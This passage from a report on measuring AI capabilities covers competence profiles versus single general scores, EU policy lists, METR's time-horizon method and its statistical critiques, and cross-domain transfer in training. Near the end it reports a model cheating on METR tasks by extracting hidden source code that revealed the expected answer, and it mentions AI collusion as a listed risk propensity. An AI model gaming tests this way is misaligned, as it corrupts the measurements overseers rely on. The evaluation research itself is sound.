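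These are conceptual arguments rather than measurements, but similar lists have entered official policy. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code that sets out how companies making the most advanced general-purpose models can comply with the European Union's AI Act. It lists 14 model capabilities as possible sources of systemic risk, including "capabilities to operate autonomously", "capabilities to adaptively learn new tasks" and "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". The list also includes offensive cyber capabilities and those related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it mixes the contents of a competence profile with those of hazard-specific tests. Separate lists cover ten propensities, such as a tendency to collude with other AI systems, and thirteen affordances and other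 factors, such as the number of users.

Companies that sign the Code agree to consider these capabilities when they identify risks, but the list doesn't require them to publish a score for each one. The list also isn't evidence that the abilities vary independently, because the drafters could reasonably have included both autonomy and planning even if every model that had one also had the other.

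Industry practice is closer to hazard-specific testing than to a competence profile. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the safety frameworks of leading AI companies generally include tests for capabilities that the companies regard as precursors of risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers threats from weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. Of these, only advanced autonomous behaviour resembles an entry in a competence profile.

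### How much the abilities vary separately

The uneven model was an extreme case. Models with the same average but less uneven abilities come much closer to the even model:

| Three abilities | Chance that all three succeed | Shortfall from the even model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.2430 | 0.1000 |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.3200 | 0.0230 |
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.60 | 0.3375 | 0.0055 |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.3430 | 0 |

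Halving the unevenness cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. The average matters much more than the unevenness. Raising the even model's abilities from 0.7 to 0.8 increases its chance from 0.343 to 0.512, while the unevenness in the second row lowers the chance only as much as reducing an even model's abilities from 0.7 to about 0.684.

We can relate this to the correlation between abilities. Suppose all three have the same spread across models, with standard deviation σ, and each pair correlates at r. For models whose abilities average m, the average shortfall is roughly

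m × σ² × (1 − r).

If m is 0.7 and σ is 0.15, the average shortfall is about 0.016 when the abilities are uncorrelated. It falls to about 0.004 at r = 0.73, the median correlation among the benchmarks that Epoch AI compared, and disappears if the abilities are perfectly correlated. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise. Even if a harm requires three abilities at once, the average is enough if models that have one of them nearly always have the others to the same degree.

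However, safety testers have reason to care about exceptions as well as averages. If one model in fifty has very uneven abilities, a general score could be badly wrong about that model even though the average shortfall across all fifty is small. The most likely exceptions are models trained for a special purpose.

To settle the second premise, researchers could repeat Desai and colleagues' comparison with several tests each of planning and adaptability, after subtracting the effects of general score and release date. They could also train a model on one ability alone and measure whether the others improve.

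The second premise may also become more or less true depending on what developers choose to build. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should give up generality as its goal. They argue that even human intelligence is specialised, because evolution shaped it for the tasks that mattered to survival. Magnus Carlsen, the best chess player in history by human standards, plays far worse than an ordinary computer program. They also argue that, given limited resources, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will outperform one that spreads its effort over all tasks.

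They propose aiming instead for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, which they consider more practical than measuring performance, because that needs a benchmark for everything a system might do. They reject both definitions of general ability discussed earlier. In their view, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence can't be achieved with finite resources, and Hendrycks and colleagues' definition wrongly treats human breadth as general.

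Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time, memory or data, and that under real constraints people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

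This dispute is mainly about what to build, and neither position implies that speed of adaptation predicts harm. Goldfeder and colleagues also still consider breadth, since they count the range of tasks a system can learn as well as how fast it learns them. But if developers followed their advice and built more specialised systems, models with the same average score would probably become more uneven in their abilities, and a general score would become a worse guide to what any one model could do.

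### Measuring each ability, and the differences between them

A profile improves on an average only through the differences between its scores, and differences are harder to measure than the scores themselves. Psychologists call the share of the variation in a score that isn't noise its reliability. If two tests have the same spread and the same reliability R, and their scores correlate at r, the reliability of the difference between them is

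(R − r) / (1 − r).

If each test has a reliability of R = 0.9 and the scores are uncorrelated, the difference between them also has a reliability of 0.9. If the scores correlate at r = 0.73, the reliability of the difference drops to 0.17/0.27, or 0.63, so more than a third of the variation in the difference is noise. Two tests that are each reliable enough to rank models can therefore be too noisy to show which models plan better than they adapt. The third premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, particularly if the second is only slightly true.

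The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, met a related difficulty in its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI and robotic systems from 1 to 5 on nine separate scales and give no overall score. The scales include language, problem solving, vision, and metacognition and critical thinking (which covers how well a system judges its own knowledge). The OECD says metacognition is hard to isolate from other kinds of reasoning because the mental processes overlap, and that existing tests often confuse a task's difficulty with the amount of metacognition it needs. The indicators, which it calls a beta version, are designed to compare AI with human skills rather than to assess danger.

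The indicators have no separate scale for planning or adaptability. Scheduling and planning appear at level 1 of the problem-solving scale, while "long-horizon, complex objectives" appear at level 4 of the scale for robots. Working in unknown or changing environments is part of level 4 of the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, and adapting to changed conditions also appears in the scales for robots, vision and social interaction. Anyone using the indicators to compare two models on these abilities would have to build new scales.

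Even a single scale can cover abilities that a model has to different degrees. The OECD places language models at level 3 in problem solving for handling problems in everyday language, but nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they can solve reliably. The evidence behind the ratings also varies widely. For vision, the OECD's experts sampled 120 applications and collected judgements from the literature, from computer scientists and from ChatGPT 4o. For knowledge, learning and memory, they inferred the level from how systems are designed. Many of the ratings concern models as old as GPT-4, so they are a better guide to the method than to current abilities.

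To check whether they can measure an ability reliably, testers could repeat each test, compare its results with those of a differently designed test of the same ability, and run both tests in more than one harness. If models that rank high on planning in one harness rank low in another, the score depends on both the model and the harness, and testers shouldn't attribute it to the model alone.

### Whether the extra scores add anything

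The fourth premise is that separate ability scores add predictive power beyond a general score (incremental validity), so the evidence for it has to come from predicting a harm, or at least a dangerous capability, on held-out data.

A simpler check is to compare models with equal general scores but different planning scores and see whether the better planners complete more of a simulated attack. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which had the same overall score from Artificial Analysis, would be a natural pair, although one pair can't establish a pattern. Even if planning scores helped predict the results, that wouldn't justify the entire profile, since the transfer and adaptability scores might still add nothing.

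### The case for one number

A general score is less noisy than the scores that make it up. If a model answers each question correctly with probability 0.7, its score on a 100-question test has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 4.6 percentage points. The average of 24 such tests has a standard error of 0.9 points. If we divide the 24 tests equally among three abilities, each ability's score has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the difference between two abilities' scores has a standard error of 2.3 points.

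Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make a more general version of this argument. They define generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks, and show that averaging over n independent tasks reduces the error in estimating it by a factor of about √n. If the tasks vary a lot, a tester needs more of them, because adding questions to the same few tasks can't make up for leaving others out.

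Dhar and colleagues also separate generality from two assumptions that often accompany it. One is that some fixed set of tasks will always represent ability well. The other is that a real inner property, intelligence, causes good performance. They reject both, partly because models' scores on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles don't match their rankings by human preference. A general score can therefore be useful even if there is no single underlying ability, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world.

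But Dhar and colleagues think a model's average score is not enough. Two models can have the same average when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, so the average can't predict how either will do on a harder set of tasks. They propose plotting each model's success rate against task difficulty and measuring how widely its successes are spread along that axis. A narrow spread counts as high generality. As written, their formula can give a stronger model lower generality, because a model that solves every task up to difficulty 4 has a wider spread than one that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder.

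The proposal sorts tasks by difficulty and not by kind, so it also doesn't replace a competence profile. Two models could have identical curves even if one fails on long tasks and the other on unfamiliar ones.

A single score also gives companies less room to select favourable results. Suppose two companies test their equally capable models on the same eight abilities. If the differences in results are independent random noise, there is a 99% chance that each model will lead on at least one ability, and each company can publicise whichever result suits it. With one score fixed in advance, the companies have no results to choose between. This protection is incomplete because whoever designs the score still chooses its tests and weights, but they make that choice once and for every model.

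General scores are also available for more models, because an index like Epoch AI's can include models that haven't all taken the same tests. And a general score might signal harms that nobody has listed. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving ample margin in a risk assessment for "unknown unknowns", dangers that assessors haven't thought of. A sudden rise in general ability would be a sensible reason to widen that margin, even if the scores for every known danger stayed the same.

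European law uses a broad first filter alongside a more detailed assessment. According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and its autonomy and access to tools also influence them. But the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold measures resources rather than ability, but like a general score it has the advantage of being a single number, and a company can calculate it without running any tests. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter say they wrote it with 5 to 15 companies in mind. They warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years and suggest considering thresholds based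 on capability.

The Code avoids averaging when it sets out who can skip independent external testing. A company can skip it for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on every relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. Under that rule, neither the uneven model (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) nor the even one (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) could qualify by comparison with the other, although their averages are identical. The rule is strict, because measurement noise alone can make a model fail. With ten benchmarks, independent errors and no margin, a model exactly as capable as the reference would meet the condition only once in 1,024 tries. A comparison of averages would pass that model about half the time, but it would be just as likely to pass the uneven model when the even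 one is the reference.

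## Planning horizon: how long a task a system can carry through

Testers have measured planning horizon more often than any other entry in a competence profile. Results such as "the model can do a two-hour task" are less simple than they sound, because people use "horizon" for at least four different quantities. An agent can have a long horizon in one sense and a short one in another.

### Four lengths of one task

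Suppose a company gives an AI agent a ledger of 2,000 payments. The agent adds each payment to a running balance and charges a fee whenever the balance falls below zero, so every balance depends on the one before it.

One meaning of horizon is lookahead depth, the number of moves an agent has to think ahead. In the ledger this is 1, because the next job is always the next line. A second is execution length, the number of dependent steps an agent carries out without a fatal mistake. The ledger requires 2,000. A third is the time a skilled person would need, which is a little under three hours at five seconds per payment. The last is running time, how long the agent works unattended. A fast model might finish the ledger in five minutes, but if the payments arrived once an hour, the same job would take 83 days without becoming any harder. If the company also wanted the payments ordered to keep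 fees as low as possible, the agent would have to look many payments ahead, even though the ledger would be the same length.

Execution length, lookahead and running time matter for different dangers. An agent needs execution length to carry out a break-in that takes forty dependent steps. Lookahead matters more if a careless early move would set off an alarm. Supervisors worry about long running times, but short ones may also be a problem, because an agent that does three hours of human work in five minutes leaves little time for anyone to stop it.

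METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements, which are based on human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR also counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem. In the ledger, the fee prevents the work from being split among several people. Without it, ten clerks could each total 200 payments and then add up their results.

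### From timed tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes METR's method. The testers first assemble a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a financial program run thirty times faster takes 8 hours. METR expanded the original set of 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1.

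METR times skilled professionals as they attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. AI agents attempt each task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

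P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. This is the S-shaped formula behind the ECI, except that METR takes a task's difficulty from the time people need and not from the models' scores.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6, roughly the average in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the chance of success is 77%. On a 16-hour task the chance is 23%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which the agent reaches ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings below four hours, so its 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. Kwa and colleagues similarly found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than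 50% horizons.

A system's chance of success can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks and people. When METR moved to the larger set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. (METR corrected a separate error in its calculations in March 2026, so these figures are no longer exact.) For models released since 2024, the horizon doubled every 109 days on the old set and every 89 days on the new one. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents'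 success rates matched the contractors' times, so a four-hour task by that standard might take an experienced employee between 13 and 48 minutes.

### Small errors and long tasks

An agent might not need any special ability to have a long horizon, as long as it makes few mistakes. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives the number of steps that half of all runs survive:

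n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

If errors are independent and every step is equally reliable, a system with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, that number rises to about 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this relationship to argue that progress on short tests can look slow while the length of task a model can complete grows rapidly. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a benchmark score but makes the horizon about ten times longer.

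If the formula were exactly right, an agent's horizon would contain the same information as its single-step accuracy, and a profile would not need to list planning horizon separately. Long tasks would still be useful for measuring that accuracy. On a test of 200 single steps, agents with accuracies of 99% and 99.9% would make an average of 2 and 0.2 mistakes, a difference that chance could easily hide. On a chain of 300 steps, they would succeed 5% and 74% of the time.

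The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied the same idea to METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggesting that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. An agent that completes half of all four-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of eight-hour ones. On this model, the 80% horizon (the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time) should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR had measured these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged from a graph, without a formal test, that his curve fitted about as well overall as METR's, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one. The model fitted people less well. About half of them succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but more than 20% succeeded at that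 length.

Hamilton (2026) then reanalyzed the data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how machines and organisms fail over time. Its additional parameter, κ, lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. The rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is less than 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the assumption of a constant rate. But the Weibull curve did not clearly fit the data better than METR's curve. Each fit better for seven of the fourteen language models Hamilton compared, and an overall test slightly favored METR's.

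All three curves can agree at 50% and still disagree widely elsewhere. For an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours, they imply the following:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 77 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 6% |
| METR's curve, slope 0.6 | 48 minutes | 71 seconds | 23% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 36 minutes | 12 seconds | 20% |

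Ord estimates that the gap between the last two at 99% reliability is even larger, a factor of 20. How much this matters depends on the harm. Someone who can repeatedly try to break into a network needs only an occasional success, so the 50% or even the 10% horizon is informative. An agent that has to avoid detection at every step needs very high reliability, and at that level we can't determine from the available data which curve is right. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

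The average failure rate can fall even if it is constant within each task, as Ord had already pointed out in 2025. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, agents fail early on the hard ones, and the runs that last are mostly on easy ones. The falling rate therefore doesn't by itself show that agents settle into a task or recover from their mistakes.

There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ in this way. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured how often an agent's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. This happened 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if only the task's length and luck mattered. Accumulated slips therefore can't fully explain METR's horizons, which also depend heavily on whether the agent can do the particular task at all.

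### Carrying out a plan that someone else made

Sinha and colleagues tested execution length on its own by giving each model the plan and all the knowledge it needed. The knowledge was a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. The plan was a sequence of words, given one per turn. The model only had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total.

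Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in the first experiment, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per step would have given it a 50% chance, and it started well above that, so it must have become less accurate along the way.

Some of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation, and some from the models' own mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers set the share of wrong answers in the earlier turns and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones the models made, which contradicts the simple formula's assumption that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, error-free history almost perfectly but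 still made more mistakes when it contained errors. The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering.

The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested managed more than six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120 (all 2025 models). If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would require 99.99% accuracy per step and Gemini's 99.81%, so a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point would make one horizon eighteen times longer than the other.

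Adding numbers is a narrow test. Unlike the ledger with its fee, a sum can also be split into parts, so a model could solve it with a shorter chain of steps. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Even so, the experiment shows that failure on a long task isn't good evidence of bad planning.

METR's tasks require both planning and execution, and planning seems to be the smaller problem. Kwa and colleagues examined 63 failed runs by two older models, a version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1. Poor planning or a poor choice of tools caused only 10 of the failures. The models gave up too early in 24 runs, repeated actions that had already failed in 14, and made errors of reasoning or mental arithmetic in 13. Repetition was far less common in o1, with 2 cases against 12 for GPT-4. The sample is small, and bad planning may well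 have contributed to some of the other failures. Still, it is misleading for a profile to list METR's time horizon under "planning". Neither METR's tasks nor the dictionary task measures lookahead depth directly.

### A general software score in units of time

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. In what they call Model 1, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are

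α − β × f(log₂ t),

where α is the AI's ability and f is a flexible curve that can never go down. The same f and the same slope β apply to every AI. Their Model 2 also gives each task a difficulty of its own, scattered around the curve. It lets related tasks resemble one another and allows for the tendency of repeated runs to end the same way.

They found that f, which relates a task's length to its difficulty for an AI, is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 25-minute task is therefore, on average, hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally impressive on METR's chart.

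Nguyen and Fithian tested their models by predicting results on whole families of related tasks that had been left out of the fitting. Both models beat a version of METR's curve on all twelve combinations of four accuracy measures and three ways of weighting the tasks. The gains came largely from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the new curves are nearly the same as METR's, so this correction matters more for the history of AI progress than for judging current systems.

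Nguyen and Fithian's most important result for competence profiles is that their ability numbers, α, closely match METR's published horizons once rescaled. The ability numbers have no natural unit, so they rescaled them with two constants chosen to fit METR's horizons as closely as possible, which gave an R² of 0.996. This fit was visibly closer than that of the horizons Model 2 produces when it converts ability back into human time. They suggest that METR may be measuring a general ability at these tasks rather than a time horizon.

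Because only two constants could be adjusted, the match would have been poor if the curve f had departed further from a straight line. It held because α depends on how an AI does on all the tasks, from the shortest to the longest, and the flat region is too small to affect it much. In practice, METR's horizon works like a general score for software work, expressed in hours because hours are easier to interpret than points on an arbitrary scale. It is hard to see how a profile could treat it as a measure of a separate ability to sustain long work.

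If such an ability existed, it should show up as a difference in slope. Two agents might both complete 90% of 15-minute tasks, while one completes 60% of four-hour tasks and the other only 30%. METR's original method allows for this by fitting a separate slope for each AI. Yet using one slope for all AIs gave better held-out predictions on eleven of Nguyen and Fithian's twelve scores. Perhaps current AIs lose reliability with length at much the same rate, or perhaps the rates differ but 228 tasks are too few to estimate 26 slopes accurately.

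This is difficult to settle because human time and difficulty are almost inseparable in METR's data, as Hamilton notes. Tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder in other ways. To look for a separate ability, testers would need tasks that grow longer without growing harder, like the ledger, and would then have to check whether agents with equal scores on short tasks differ on the long ones. The result also covers only software tasks, and METR's comparison of other fields found similar growth but very different horizons.

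### A much weaker effect of length in other jobs

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied a far wider range of work. They started with the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks and kept those where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. The analysis covers 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that they came from AI. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The workers also estimated how long the task would take a person, and the median estimate was 2.75 hours.

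The models succeeded 60% of the time, and task length made little difference. Making a task ten times longer lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the drop was 1.08, which would reduce a 60% success rate to 34%. The true difference may be larger, because METR's average slope for individual agents is 0.6 per doubling, or about 2 per tenfold increase. Software tasks alone don't explain the difference, since the drop for computing and mathematical jobs was 0.29. In about half of the job families, including legal work and healthcare support, length had no statistically significant effect.

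A time horizon is not very informative when the curve is this flat. The formula that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all their models gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of less than three seconds. Growth in the horizon is also hard to interpret. They estimate that the length of task the best models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend. But with a slope of 0.27, a doubling corresponds to a rise in success from 60% to only 62%, compared with 60% to 73% at METR's average slope. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report success rates. METR takes a similar view of flat curves. When it compared fields, it left data in which human time barely predicted success out of its main analysis.

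Mertens and colleagues suggest that success falls steeply with task length when longer tasks contain many more steps that all have to go right, and slowly when the extra time goes into work where no single error is fatal. A bug in one line can ruin a day's programming, for example, while a weak paragraph rarely ruins a day's report. On this account, tasks are hard for AI because of their execution length, meaning the number of steps that must succeed in a row, and hours are only a rough substitute for it. To judge how likely an agent is to complete an attack, one would then want to know the execution length, since the number of hours an expert would need could be misleading.

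The study's design may also have flattened the curve. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. They never opened a file, used a tool or dealt with the consequences of an earlier action. A task that would take a person several days therefore became a single written reply, which tests knowledge and judgement more than the ability to carry work through. Most of the workers also saw the AI's answers before estimating how long a person would need. Errors in those estimates would weaken the apparent effect of task length, although Mertens and colleagues calculate that the estimates would have to be off by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR.

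### The limits of current measurements

METR considers horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has human timings for 5 of those and estimates for the other 26.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much the results depend on the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. If those times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raises horizons by 28–47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more secure than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave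 harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also affect the trend.

Cheating makes the estimates even more uncertain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had previously run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is more than 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust.

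There is no neutral way to score an attempt in which a model cheats, because the result reflects both its capability and its propensity to cheat. A model that steals an answer hasn't shown that it can do the software task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its horizon. But the model has shown some skill at finding weaknesses in a computer system, which matters for cyberattacks, and counting the attempt as a failure leaves that out. METR still concluded from GPT-5.6 Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model was not far beyond other leading models in software and research. It therefore used evidence about general ability where the horizon measurement was inadequate.

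METR published a new assessment in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that requires judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results concern judgement as much as task length, so they aren't evidence that the models' horizons are short.

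In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on the companies' own work, which is messier than METR's tasks. He also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon on such work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Kwa and colleagues had found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

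Longer tasks will let METR measure longer horizons, but those horizons may not be on the same scale as current ones. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no reason to expect the nearly straight relationship between human time and difficulty to continue beyond the present tasks. If it flattens again between 30 and 300 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a model's horizon could grow tenfold with only a small improvement in ability.

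## Domain transfer: whether skill in one field carries to another

METR's time horizon covers software work. Domain transfer partly determines whether a longer software horizon should also make us worry more about hacking or biology. Transfer is harder to measure than planning horizon because we can't infer it from a finished model's scores.

### Transfer and breadth

Transfer is an effect of training. For two fields A and B,

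transfer from A to B = score in B with training in A − score in B without it.

Breadth just means being good at both. Suppose developers train models C and D on programming and change nothing else:

| | Programming, before | Programming, after | Network intrusion, before | Network intrusion, after | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 30 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Model D | 30 | 60 | 35 | 50 | 15 |

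The finished models have equal breadth, and each scores 60 in programming and 50 in intrusion, but skill transferred between the two fields only in D. No test of the finished models can distinguish them.

Today, C and D would give the same help to someone who wants to break into a network. But if the pattern holds, a further round of training that raised each model's programming score by 10 points would add about 5 points to D's intrusion score and nothing to C's. Knowing how much skill transfers would therefore help testers forecast a dangerous ability that nobody trained the model to have.

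Near transfer, or improvement on new tasks within the same field, is much more common than transfer between fields. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a model on the easier tasks in WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and its success rate on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports that agents trained on jobs of up to 14 tool calls also improved on jobs of 16 to 28, and on new combinations of familiar software environments. The smallest model's gains on longer jobs faded late in training. These results don't show whether an agent that is good at shopping tasks would also be better at laboratory work.

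### What outside testers don't know

Developers of leading models disclose little about their training data, so if a model does well in a supposedly new field, outsiders can't establish that the field was new to it. Developers can also train towards particular tests, which Epoch AI acknowledges could make its index overestimate some models. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to train models to do better on them.

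Test material also leaks into training data. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled 92,000 problems from public collections. They removed 27.2% of the mathematics problems as duplicates, because many collections reuse the same old competition questions. They also discarded problems that a weak model solved more often than a strong one. They suspected the answer keys were wrong and the weak model had memorised the wrong answers during earlier training.

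There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between two fields. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one simulated environment and tested them in others. In SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, agents handle objects much as they do in ALFWorld, a simulated house. Yet training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared agents for SciWorld better than training in ALFWorld did. Neither realism nor similar wording was the main influence on transfer, so a field that seems distant to a tester may be close for the model.

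Finally, developers can make a model broader by adding training data from more subjects. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model on mathematics, science and logic together. It scored 80% on mathematics, 40% on science and 95% on logic, while models trained on only one of these subjects scored 83%, 38% and 88% respectively on their own subject. A model can become broad this way even if nothing it learns in one subject helps with another.

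### Training on one field at a time

Researchers can avoid several of these problems by training a model themselves. They take a model whose weights are public, record its scores, train it on one field and retest it on the others. Most recent experiments use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model's undisclosed earlier training affects its scores before and after the new training, so it can't account for the difference by itself. But it can affect how much the model gains, for instance if the new training makes memorised material easier to use.

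Yang and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems from a single field. The gains, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +26 | +9 | +9 | +4 |
| Science | +21 | +27 | +4 | +2 |
| Logic | +24 | +13 | +77 | +3 |
| Puzzles | +18 | +19 | +13 | +27 |

Almost any training improved mathematics scores, but logic and puzzle scores each improved mainly with training in that same field. Small differences in the table mean little, because the four copies' mathematics scores already ranged from 36% to 42% at the first training step, when the copies were still nearly identical.

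Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other fields. They improved little at logic, predicting what a program will do, or reasoning about tables unless they were trained on those tasks directly. Even in mathematics and programming, training on other fields raised scores much more on the easier tests than on the harder ones.

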